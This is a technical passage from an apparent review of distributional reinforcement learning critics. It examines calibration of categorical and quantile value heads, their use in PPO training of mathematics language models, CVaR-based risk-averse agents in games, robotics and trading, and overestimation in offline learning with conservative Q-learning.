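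Haußmann and Kandemir did not compare the distributions of alternative actions, so their results don't show whether the critics would pass the safer-action test despite these errors.

None of these studies reports the interval coverage of a trained categorical head. The closest related work, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), uses held-out data to set the width of return intervals with a target coverage of 90%, rather than testing heads. Its method is a wrapper around other estimators, including quantile learning.

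The variance formulas for perfectly trained heads can be used to predict how well HL-Gauss intervals cover the returns. Suppose the returns are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of one bin, and the head has learned from full observed returns at the default smoothing. Its standard deviation is then about 1.28 bins, and its 80% interval should contain 90% of returns. With one-step targets, the interval is too narrow instead, and the error is much larger. In the earlier environment with independent random rewards at every step, the 80% interval would contain only about 14% of returns if the smoothing is small. Testing HL-Gauss critics against simulated returns would take little compute and could check both figures.

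### Rare events and the resolution of a head

Bootstrapping can make quantile heads miss rare disasters, and their equal weights also limit which probabilities they can represent. With $M$ particles, those probabilities must be multiples of $1/M$. Haußmann and Kandemir prove that if an event has probability $p$ below $1/(2M)$, any such head assigns it either zero or more than $2p$, however the head was trained. With 128 particles, the smallest nonzero probability is 0.78%.

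One experiment used a short chain where a risky action leads to a catastrophe two steps later with a probability of 0.5%. The six particle critics, with 128 particles each, typically misjudged this probability by a factor of more than 100 because their estimates had in effect left out the catastrophe. Their errors in the 0.1% CVaR were between 67 and 120. SVDRL draws samples from its smooth description of the distribution, so a fixed number of particles does not limit those samples. It misjudged the probability by a factor of about 1.2 and had a CVaR error of 6.9. With 2,048 particles, the best particle critic had a CVaR error of 0.3, lower than SVDRL's, but its probability estimate was still somewhat worse.

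A categorical head has no such floor. A softmax can assign a bin 0.5% as easily as 50%, and Haußmann and Kandemir instead name bin width as the head's main source of error. In principle, this helps agents designed to avoid rare losses, provided that the support extends low enough to include those losses. But a critic that can represent a probability may still fail to learn it. In the same chain, a quantile critic with 1,000 outputs had a floor of 0.1%, well below the catastrophe's probability, and its 0.1% CVaR was still off by 62.

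The same kind of critic could also predict danger where there was little or none. In a resource-gathering game where enemies can kill the agent, the critic's estimate of the probability of death under a safe policy was off by 27 percentage points. Tuning the learning rate, with the same environment and data source, reduced this error to 3 points, so most of the false risk came from how the critic was trained.

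Simulated returns also have limited resolution, because a finite set of rollouts can miss rare events. An event with a probability of 0.5% per rollout has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 rollouts, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 14% chance of not appearing in 2,000. When the rollouts miss an event, a head that correctly included it can look less accurate than one that ignored it. Checking the far tail requires many more rollouts, or a simulator that can make rare events happen more often and correct for that afterwards.

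## Measurements on language model critics

A language model is easy to restart from a saved state because the state is only text. An experimenter can give the model half of a solution to a maths problem, have it finish the solution hundreds of times, and count how often the answer is correct. Language model critics therefore suit the kind of audit that Prasad ran on games. *Start Classifying* includes such an audit, although it tests only the mean of the histogram.

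### Predicting whether the answer will be right

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. At the end, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With no other rewards and no discounting, the return from any partial answer is 0 or 1. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability $p$ that the model will finish it correctly.

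PPO uses the critic's estimate $V$ of this probability to assign credit. In this setting, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the estimate at that point, $r - V$. If the critic estimates a 20% chance of success and the attempt succeeds, the next token gets an advantage of 0.8, compared with only 0.1 if the estimate was 90%. Any error in the estimate changes the advantage by the same amount.

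*Start Classifying* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, using the same PPO procedure with several critics. The standard critic outputs one number and is trained with squared error. The HL-Gauss critic has 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1. There are also three controls. Two have the same 101 bins, but one uses one-hot targets (all the probability on the nearest bin) and the other uses two-hot targets. The third has just two bins, for right and wrong. The scores below are averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem.

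| Critic | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two-bin | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| One-hot | 14.9% | 43.5% |
| Two-hot | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

HL-Gauss also beat squared error with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base (17.2% against 15.3%), and on questions the model answers using a search engine (47.1% against 44.9%). The paper concludes from the controls that neither a larger output layer nor classification alone explains the gain.

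The gap between one-hot and two-hot is suspiciously large, though. The critics train on the final reward without bootstrapping, so every target is 0 or 1. On this grid, both values lie very close to the centre of a bin. A two-hot target puts about 92% of the probability on that bin and 8% on its neighbour, while a one-hot target puts 100% on it. The two training problems are nearly identical, yet accuracy on one of the five problem sets was 37.4% with two-hot and 27.8% with one-hot. The paper gives one score per method and doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

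### How accurate the probabilities are

The calibration test uses AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. It takes a partial answer from each of four positions in every attempt, which gives 7,680 partial answers. It then estimates the true success probability of each from 256 continuations, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

The paper reports three standard metrics without defining them. The Brier score is usually the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

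$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (V_i - o_i)^2.$$

For the expected calibration error, the tester sorts the predictions into groups of similar size, such as all those between 0.7 and 0.8. In each group $B_k$, the tester compares the average prediction $\bar V_k$ with the share of successes $\bar o_k$ and then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\bar V_k - \bar o_k\big|.$$

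The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between the predicted and observed success rates in any bin. A critic that gave every partial answer the overall success rate would have no calibration error, but it would have a poor Brier score because it would score promising and hopeless attempts the same.

Training the critic with HL-Gauss instead of squared error reduced the Brier score by 19.4%, the expected calibration error by 18.4% and the maximum calibration error by 27.9%, from 0.42 to 0.30. In its worst group of predictions, the HL-Gauss critic's average prediction therefore still differed from the observed frequency by 30 percentage points.

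The improvement in the Brier score is surprising because the standard critic was trained to minimise that score, which is the squared error on targets of 0 and 1. Both losses have the same ideal solution, $V = p$, so the difference must come from how training proceeds and how well the critics generalise to new problems. This agrees with the conclusion of Imani and colleagues that HL-Gauss helps by making optimisation easier.

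The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The paper does not specify whether its Brier score compares predictions with single outcomes or with the estimates from 256 continuations. Against single outcomes, even a perfect critic has an average score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability of success, so a 19.4% reduction in the total would mean a larger reduction in the avoidable error. The 7,680 partial answers also come from only 30 problems, so the effective sample is much smaller than 7,680. Each critic also learned alongside its own policy. If a single policy wrote all the continuations, the test scored at least one critic against a policy it had not trained with, a mismatch that Groom and colleagues criticised in an earlier comparison. The mismatch is probably minor here, since the two policies have similar accuracy on AIME24 (34.3% and 35.2%).

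The critics differed most on partial answers with a success probability between 0 and 0.5, where the squared-error critic had a Brier score of 0.296 and the HL-Gauss critic had 0.121. A critic that always output 0.5 would have scored 0.25 or lower, which is better than the squared-error critic. The squared-error critic mostly overestimated these answers' chances of success, which is more dangerous for a cautious agent than underestimating them.

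*Start Classifying* also presents the balance of the advantages as a sign of calibration. On AIME24, the squared-error critic gave successful attempts an average advantage of +0.227 and failed ones −0.597, while HL-Gauss gave +0.458 and −0.466. But equal sizes are not always correct. A calibrated critic's errors average out to zero, so if a share $q$ of the attempts succeed,

$$q\,\bar A_{\text{success}} = (1-q)\,\big|\bar A_{\text{failure}}\big|.$$

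The two sizes should be equal only when half of the attempts succeed. The squared-error critic's figures would be right if 72% of attempts succeeded, but these policies succeed only about 35% of the time, so that critic was almost certainly too optimistic. The HL-Gauss critic's figures would be right at a success rate of 50%, which is plausible because the comparison leaves out problems where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. If the success rate on the remaining problems was still 35%, however, the HL-Gauss critic overestimated by 14 percentage points on average.

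### Why the spread adds little to the mean

PPO never receives the spread, and tests of mean calibration usually say nothing about it either. But a return that can only be 0 or 1 has a Bernoulli distribution, which a single number describes completely:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G) = p(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right).$$

After perfect training, an HL-Gauss head that learns from final rewards has one bump at 0 and one at 1, with weights $1-p$ and $p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The smoothing adds a standard deviation of only about 0.01 to each bump, while chance alone gives the return a standard deviation of up to 0.5. In a matching example from *Start Classifying*, the critic's histogram has probability near both ends early in an answer, and later it gathers near 1 in the correct attempt and near 0 in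 the wrong one. Any probability placed on returns near 0.5 would be an error, since no answer can receive half a point.

An action with a higher $p$ dominates one with a lower $p$, so any risk measure that never prefers worse outcomes either ranks the two as the mean does or ties them. CVaR produces many ties. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is zero for every $p$ up to 0.9, so it cannot distinguish a 20% chance of success from an 85% chance. Penalising variance can be worse. An agent that maximised the mean minus one standard deviation would score a 30% chance of success at −0.16 and certain failure at 0, so it would choose certain failure.

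*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this all-or-nothing behaviour in training. Its method has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the $K$-quantile of the group's rewards, instead of their mean, from each reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, that quantile can only be 0 or 1, so it contains less information than the success rate $p$. It is 0 on hard questions, where $p \le 1-K$, so training reinforces the rare successes, and 1 on easier ones, so training penalises the remaining failures.

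Caution can change the decision when the agent has a safe alternative. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer a certain 0.6. With $p = 0.8$, answering has a mean of 0.8 and a 10% CVaR of 0. An agent that maximises the mean answers, and an agent that maximises CVaR declines. The cautious agent answers only if

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{0.1} > 0.6, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.96.$$

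Caution raises the threshold for answering from 0.60 to 0.96, but the agent still needs only $p$ to apply it, though $p$ must be accurate. If the critic outputs 0.97 when the true probability is 0.90, the agent answers even though the true CVaR is 0. That error of 7 points is much smaller than the HL-Gauss critic's 30-point error in its worst group.

Uncertainty about $p$ itself is another reason for caution. Suppose the critic outputs 0.7 for two types of problem. The first is familiar, and its true success rate is 0.7. The second is new, and its true rate is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.45. The difference doesn't matter for a single answer, which has a 0.7 chance of being correct either way. For a batch of 100 answers of the same type, the expected number correct is 70 in both cases, but the worst tenth of batches averages about 62 for the familiar type and 38 for the new one. A perfectly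 trained head could output the same two-peaked distribution for both types, so the agent would need a separate measure of how uncertain $p$ is.

The Bernoulli argument fails when rewards have more than two levels. In the tool-use experiments of *Start Classifying*, a correct answer earns 1, or 2 if the model took more than two turns, and a wrong answer can earn a small bonus for extra turns. A plan that always earns 1 then has a lower mean but a much higher 10% CVaR than a plan that earns 2 with probability 0.6 and close to 0 otherwise. Reward models that grade conversations on a continuous scale can create similar trade-offs. In such tasks, a critic's spread could matter to a cautious agent, and a calibrated mean would not be enough.

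### Training with the whole distribution

Several recent methods train language models with a critic that learns a distribution of returns. On right-or-wrong tasks, this distribution contains no information about risk beyond $p$, so the methods' gains must come from easier training or from a change in what the training rewards.

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, designed their method for rewards that are often wrong. Their critic has three heads with 200 quantiles each and averages them. It computes an advantage for every quantile and then gives PPO the average of these. But the average of the differences is the difference of the averages:

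$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(r + \gamma\,\theta_j(s') - \theta_j(s)\big) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the $j$-th of $M$ quantiles and $V$ is their mean. PPO therefore receives exactly what an ordinary critic with the same means would provide. The distribution can influence the policy only through its effect on how the means develop in training.

DVPO also distorts the distribution on purpose. One term in its loss penalises the lower tail only when it is wider than the target's, and the upper tail only when it is narrower. This is meant to filter out misleading bad rewards while keeping the signal from good outcomes, which is reasonable when many labels are wrong. Measuring risk calls for the opposite asymmetry, because compressing the lower tail hides the worst outcomes. Another term penalises means below the target but not above it, which pushes the estimated probability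 of success upward when the targets are 0 and 1.

*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quantile heads with a flow critic, the type that Groom and colleagues tested on a robot task. It keeps losses that shape the two tails and adds others that make the flow's paths more consistent. Both papers start from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. For science and mathematics, the training labels come from a majority vote among five of the model's own answers, so some are wrong. The table shows average scores after training on each type of task.

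| Training task | Before training | PPO | DVPO | DFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| Mathematics | 34.6% | 34.7–34.8% | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| Dialogue, shorter training | 86.3% | 85.2% | 86.8% | – |
| Dialogue, 1,000 steps | 86.3% | 61.6% | – | 87.3% |

The clearest benefit is stability. After 1,000 steps, PPO's dialogue score had collapsed, while DFPO's had risen slightly. The gains in the first two rows are averages over seven test sets and depend heavily on one small set, AIME24, which accounts for more than half of DVPO's lead over PPO after training on mathematics.

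Ablations that add one component at a time suggest that learning the distribution was not enough by itself. After training on science, plain quantile regression scored 36.6%, slightly below PPO. DVPO's largest gain, 1.4 points, came from making its three heads agree, and shaping the tails added another 1.0. In DFPO, switching to a flow added 1.7 points, but a loss that fits the averages of both tails raised the score only from 38.32% to 38.35%.

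DFPO uses the spread directly in one place, to weight each state in the critic's training, which added 0.1 points. The weight grows with the flow's sensitivity to its random input, which is larger when the predicted distribution is wider, so the states with the most spread get the most weight. The paper nevertheless describes it as a confidence weight that reduces the effect of noise.

Neither paper's main experiments check the predicted distributions against repeated continuations. DVPO's "tail calibration" is a loss that matches the tails of the prediction to those of the training target. Both papers plot predicted distributions for a single token, and the plots show that the losses gave the tails their intended shape, but not whether that shape is accurate.

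*DisPPO* argues for learning a distribution because the same partial answer may lead to very different outcomes. This argument is weaker in mathematics, where $p$ fully describes the distribution over the two possible outcomes, than in training on human preferences, where rewards can take many values. The method outperformed strong existing methods in both settings, as well as in writing database queries and multi-step tool use, with little extra training overhead.

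In *$Q\sharp$*, the distribution has a definite role in the mathematics. The method steers a fixed reference model toward higher rewards while penalising departures from it. The correct value of an action under this objective is

$$\eta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{G/\eta}\big],$$

where $G$ is the return if the reference model finishes the answer and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In general this depends on the whole distribution of $G$. For right-or-wrong rewards it becomes $\eta\log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\eta})$, so an accurate $p$ is again sufficient.

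In *Beyond Scalar Critics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues go further than DVPO by letting the tails affect the policy's training signal. Their critic learns both a categorical and a quantile distribution, and the method amplifies advantages according to the tails identified as informative. They report an overall 24.1% improvement over PPO on mathematical problems. A false tail would directly change which tokens the training reinforces, so errors in the spread could do harm even when the critic's means are accurate.

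## Benchmark and robot trials of agents that act on the lower tail

Most of the language model methods reduce the critic's distribution to a mean before it reaches the policy. Since 2018, researchers in games, simulated control and robotics have built agents that choose every action by the lower tail of the distribution, then measured their scores, falls and collisions. Because such a trial tests the whole agent, it can show that the agent became safer but gives only indirect evidence that the spread was accurate.

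### From a histogram to an action

At each step, the agent reads the head's distribution for every available action, computes a risk measure such as CVaR for each, and takes the action with the highest result. With a categorical head, the CVaR comes from the lowest bins, as in the earlier five-bin example. Action A below has the histogram from that example, and action B is a safer alternative:

| | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Mean | 10% CVaR |
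|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 4.0 | −7 |
| Action B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 3.15 | −1 |

For action B, the worst tenth of outcomes has probability 0.02 at −5 and 0.08 at 0, which averages −1. An agent chooses A if it maximises the mean and B if it maximises the 10% CVaR. The choice switches at $\alpha = 0.78$, so even a mildly cautious agent gives up 0.85 of expected return for the better tail. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) applies CVaR maximisation to C51 to build risk-averse traders.

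The calculation is simpler with a quantile head. If the head has 200 quantiles and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent averages the lowest 20. IQN takes a cumulative probability as input, so in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) draw 32 random inputs between 0 and $\alpha$ and average the outputs. If the head predicts costs instead of rewards, the bad outcomes are in the upper tail, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples from that tail.

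A robot that sets its motor forces on a continuous scale cannot compare every possible action, so it uses a separate actor network, which learns to output actions with a high CVaR by following the gradient of the critic's estimate.

Most of these agents also apply the rule in their training targets, and so have the time inconsistency described earlier.

### Higher scores on Atari

Dabney and colleagues tested IQN with several risk measures on six Atari games. In Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse versions clearly beat the ordinary agent. The more cautious one, which used the 10% CVaR, lost some performance in Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did clearly worse than the ordinary agent in three games.

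The experiment compared average scores, so it does not show whether the worst games improved. The gains are puzzling because the ordinary agent maximises the average, so a cautious agent could not beat it on that measure if both learned perfectly. Dabney and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that risk aversion may act as a heuristic for staying alive longer, which often goes with a higher score. Another possible reason is that choosing the action with the highest estimate favours overestimated actions, and using low quantiles may offset this.

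Either mechanism could work even if the tail is inaccurate. For a bell-shaped histogram with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the 10% CVaR is about $\mu - 1.75\sigma$, so any false spread acts as a penalty. As shown earlier, the spread from C51's projection can build up over a long path even when the outcome is certain, so the agent may prefer short paths.

A preference for shorter routes prevents accidents if a longer route means more exposure to traffic, but causes them if the shortcut leads past a cliff. If false spread grows in proportion to the value, so that $\sigma = c\mu$ for positive values, the CVaR is $(1 - 1.75c)\mu$, and the agent picks the action with the lowest value once $c$ exceeds 0.57.

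Comparing the cautious agent with a mean-based agent can help separate these effects from a real response to risk. The mean-based agent maximises expected return, but the designer adds an extra penalty for each collision or each step and tries many penalty sizes. If one of these sizes reproduces the cautious agent's results, those results are not evidence that the cautious agent's estimated lower tail contains useful information.

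### Grid worlds, insulin and simulated walkers

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) reports an early trial with a categorical head. The agent used a C51 network with 51 bins per action and estimated CVaR from 50 samples of the predicted return. Its tasks included deciding when to replace a machine and dosing insulin for simulated patients, with random delays of up to 15 minutes before a dose. On machine replacement, the paper reports similar gains at risk levels of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. This is consistent with an earlier result from Groom and colleagues, in which C51 found the policy with the best CVaR on a machine-replacement problem.

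Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that gives equal weight to the mean and the 10% quantile of the return when choosing actions. Its head models the cumulative distribution function as a continuous curve, so it is neither a categorical nor a quantile head. They compared the agent with DQN on three grids of nine squares. In one, a safe target gives a reward of 0.3 on average, while a risky one gives about 1 with probability 75% and about −1 otherwise. DQN chose the risky target and the cautious agent chose the safe one. The cautious agent's mean total reward was 0.10, compared with 0.30 for DQN, but its 10% quantile was −0.13, compared with −1.25. In the third grid, the cautious agent's 10% quantile was 0.02, compared with −1.03 for DQN, and the means were nearly the same.

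In the other two grids the safe route is longer, so a preference for short paths cannot explain the results. With the risk term switched off, the agent also performed much like DQN, which suggests the term itself made the difference. But in the first grid a larger penalty could have done the same, since a mean-based agent would choose the safe target if the designer counted the loss as more than 1.8 instead of 1. Unlike CVaR, the 10% quantile also does not account for any disaster with a probability below 10%, however large.

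In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) aimed to make agents robust to disturbances. They trained simulated walking and running robots with a critic that represents returns by 51 samples and learns through a quantile loss. They then added noise to the motor forces at three strengths and ran 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs. On BipedalWalker, every cautious agent outperformed the mean-based version, with or without noise. The best risk level was the average of the worst 90% of returns on HalfCheetah and the average of the worst half on Walker2d.

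In theory, maximising CVaR protects against errors in the simulator because its dual form gives bad outcomes more weight, but it can only reweight outcomes that occur in training. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are deterministic after the random starting position, and so is the trained policy. The true return from a given state and action is therefore essentially a single number, with the same CVaR at every risk level. Most of the spread that the cautious agents acted on must have come from training, for instance from changes in the policy or errors in the critic. The agents did become more robust, but this can't be because their critics had measured the risk in the environment.

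### A robot in an office

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) included a mean-based agent with an extra penalty, which the trials on Atari, in the grid worlds and with the walkers lacked. A wheeled robot has to pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. The risk-conditioned agent's critic is a quantile head, and both the critic and the actor take the risk level as an input, so the user can change it without retraining.

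The agents trained in 500 simulated environments and were tested on 50 new ones, with ten episodes in each. The robot had either a narrow view ahead or sparse readings in all directions. Besides CVaR, the risk-sensitive agents used a power-law measure that puts more weight on lower quantiles. At a setting of −1, this measure equals the expected value of the lower of two independent returns, and at −2, the expected value of the lowest of three. The penalty agents had a critic that estimated a single number, and their collision penalty was 1, 1.5 or 2 times the normal size.

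| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based, normal penalty | 1.60 | 494 | 1.23 | 491 |
| Mean-based, 1.5 × penalty | 1.50 | 492 | 1.17 | 492 |
| Mean-based, 2 × penalty | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| Quantile head, risk-neutral | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Quantile head, 25% CVaR | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Quantile head, power law at −1.5 | 0.48 | 512 | 0.17 | 479 |

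Choi and colleagues conclude that acting on the distribution can work better than raising the penalty. But even the risk-neutral quantile agent collided less often than every penalty agent. That advantage accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the best penalty agent and the 25% CVaR agent in both sensor settings. No penalty tested was more than twice the normal size, so a larger one might have closed more of the gap.

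Average reward and average collisions are both expectations. Leaving discounting aside, an ideal mean-based agent cannot lose to another agent on both, because the other agent would then have a higher expected return after the penalty. Yet with the narrow view, the power-law agent beat all three penalty agents on both measures, so the penalty agents must have fallen well short of the best policy for their own objective. This suggests that the quantile critic helped the robot learn, but it is little evidence that its estimate of the lower tail was accurate. A better test would compare the worst tenth of episodes, which a penalty on average collisions doesn't directly optimise.

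More direct evidence comes from changing the risk level within one trained network. With sparse readings, collisions fell from 0.55 to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.19 as the CVaR level went from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%. The CVaR level clearly controls how cautious the agent is. However, an agent that simply became more timid everywhere could produce the same pattern, and the results for each risk measure come from a single trained agent.

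The real-world test took place in an office, where each agent drove a 53.7-metre course once in each direction. The mean-based agent collided five times in its two runs. Eight risk-averse settings, each with a quantile critic, had two collisions in total over 16 runs. One of them was much slower than the mean-based agent (141 and 128 seconds against 115 and 111), but several were as fast or faster. The real-world test included no risk-neutral quantile agent and no penalty agent, so it cannot separate the effect of caution from that of a better critic.

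Choi and colleagues cite *Quantile QT-Opt*, a 2020 robot-grasping method with a quantile head, which outperformed non-distributional methods on real-world grasping data. They used the power-law measure in navigation because it had worked well in that method.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer trials with quantile heads make the basic procedure look weaker. Moghimi and Ku compared it with their own method, which optimises the risk of the whole episode and gives the agent a memory of past rewards. One task was to land a spacecraft in simulated wind. The table shows means and standard deviations across five training runs.

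| How the agent chooses actions | Mean return | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no memory | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| 20% CVaR at each step, no memory | 18.5 ± 22.1 | −18.8 ± 31.7 |
| 20% CVaR of the whole episode | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
| Mean, with memory | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| Half mean, half 20% CVaR, with memory | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

The risk-neutral agent with memory had a better 20% CVaR than either agent that tried to maximise it. Runs varied too much to rank the agents firmly, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better tail comes from a cautious rule. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to "blindness to success", a known problem in which an agent that attends only to its worst outcomes learns too little from its good ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the problem by gradually making the agent more cautious, so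 that it reaches its final risk level only after 80% of training. That method learns from the returns of complete episodes and needs no value distribution, so it would be another useful comparison for agents with a distributional head.

In their other main comparison, where the agent trades an asset whose price tends to return to its average, caution at each step did improve the tail. The 20% CVaR rose from −1.76 for the mean-based agent to −0.17, while the mean profit fell from 1.40 to 0.40. However, an agent that never traded would presumably have a CVaR of zero, which is better than either. When the target was the 50% CVaR, the agent that was cautious at each step reached 0.14, about half of what the methods for whole episodes achieved.

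Inactivity is easier to see in *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents that traded cryptocurrency futures with borrowed money. One baseline was a risk-averse QR-DQN agent, which has a quantile head. Over six months of test data, it lost 4% on one currency and 6% on another. Its volatilities were 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 2.6 to 7.7 for the other agents in those markets, so it was probably holding almost nothing. On a third currency, BNB, it traded actively, and its lower-tail estimates, learned from past prices, did not protect it. It lost 69%, while ordinary DQN lost 56%.

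CVaR can also improve safety without a value head. *DiffCVaR* (2026) puts it in a barrier function, a constraint that limits how a robot may move near obstacles. In a test with 30 obstacles, more than in training, the robot collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, but its trajectories took nearly three times as long.

The clearest recent gains with a categorical distribution come from a planner in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The planner uses tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state before choosing an action. The paper's CATSO method keeps a histogram for every action in the tree and adds a count to the nearest bin whenever a simulated future returns a value. It therefore doesn't need a neural network to estimate the histogram from similar states. A second method, PATSO, stores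 the values themselves as particles.

CATSO also separates randomness in outcomes from uncertainty due to limited data. To decide which action to simulate next, it draws a random histogram consistent with the counts so far and computes its CVaR. Each histogram describes the randomness in outcomes, while the variation between draws reflects the uncertainty from limited data and shrinks as the counts grow. The planner uses this variation only to explore, and bases its final choice on the CVaR of the average histogram. Each state passes only one number back up the tree, as in one-step HL-Gauss, but that number is an average of CVaRs, so it still reflects risk several steps ahead.

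Trinh and colleagues tested both methods on five small problems, with 50 random seeds and 200 evaluation runs per seed. The problems included a betting game with a risk of bankruptcy and a maze where a guard watches the short route. Both methods had better worst-case returns and fewer catastrophes than planners that store only means, though those planners remained competitive on average return. In the maze and in a similar problem with a cliff, the safe route is the longer one, so a bias toward short paths would have hurt the results. But the baselines had no tuned penalty, and in every problem the action with the best mean differs from the one with the best CVaR, so any method with a roughly correct estimate of the lower tail should beat them.

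Part of the spread in CATSO's value estimates comes from the method, which starts every histogram with one imaginary outcome in each bin. Suppose there are 51 bins and 100 simulations of an action have all returned the same value, in the middle of the range. The other 50 bins still hold a third of the probability, and the 10% CVaR consists entirely of imaginary outcomes. Reducing those bins' share to 1% takes about 5,000 simulations of that action. A fast simulator can run that many for the immediate choice, but actions deeper in the tree get far fewer.

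## Offline learning experiments: where the pessimism comes from

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or a robot's old logs. Unlike CATSO, which can simulate an uncertain action another thousand times, it cannot try anything out while it learns. The usual way to handle actions that the data barely cover is pessimism, which means deliberately lowering their value estimates. Several offline methods learn a full return distribution, but in the methods covered here, the pessimism comes from a separate component rather than from the distribution's spread.

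### How a fixed dataset inflates values

Suppose a state offers three actions. The dataset has thousands of examples of action A, which is truly worth 5, and none of B or C, which are each worth 3. The network has learned A's value correctly. For B and C it has to generalise from other inputs, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, which makes it either 7 or −1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

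| Estimates for B and C | Probability | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is 7 | 75% | 7 | 3 |
| Both are −1 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent expects 6.5 on average and gets 3.5. This happens because taking the maximum favors estimates with positive errors.

Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier states, because their targets include the inflated maximum. The best action here is worth 5, so this state adds 1.5 of overestimation. If every state on a long path offers a similar choice, and the estimates for untried actions rise along with the rest, the total overestimation $e$ satisfies $e = 1.5 + \gamma e$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 150$.

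An agent that could act would soon try B, receive about 3 and lower its estimate. Overestimation is almost useful there, because it leads the agent to try the actions it is most wrong about. An offline agent gets no new data to correct the error, and longer training can make the error worse. When ordinary actor-critic agents are trained on recordings of the simulated HalfCheetah robot, their performance first improves and then collapses, and a larger dataset does not generally prevent this.

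A histogram for each action might not help. Suppose A's returns are 0 or 10 with equal probability. A good head gives A two spikes, with a mean of 5 and a 10% CVaR of 0. For B, the head may output a narrow peak at 7, with a CVaR close to 7. The agent then chooses B whether it maximizes the mean or the CVaR, and B's lead is larger under the CVaR (about 7, against 2 under the mean). The CVaR would protect the agent if B's histogram were wide, but nothing in the dataset would make it wide.

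A categorical head limits overestimation because its mean cannot exceed the top bin. With a support from −10 to 10, an estimate of 150 is impossible. But the designer sets that limit without looking at the data, and an action with an overestimated value can still rank highest within it.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the known guarantees for offline learning, which depend on how well the data cover the states that the learned policy would visit. The usual coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 100, and the amount of data needed grows with the coefficient. If the data never include a state that the policy visits, the coefficient is infinite, and no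 method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. For poorly covered problems, Steier recommends estimating a policy's value as an interval and waiting for more data before deploying it.

### A penalty on untried actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, dates from 2020 and is still a common baseline. Its critic outputs a single number $Q(s,a)$ for each action. Besides the usual error on bootstrapped targets, it minimises

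$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right),$$

where both averages run over the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate in a state, so training lowers that estimate. The second term raises the estimates of actions that the dataset contains.

In the three-action example, when the estimates for A, B and C are 5, 7 and −1, the penalty pulls B down with a strength of $0.88\alpha$, pulls A up with nearly the same strength and barely affects C. The ordinary training error holds A near 5, because the data include A. Nothing holds B's estimate in place, so it keeps falling. When it reaches 2, the pull is only about $0.05\alpha$, and the agent has switched to A well before then.

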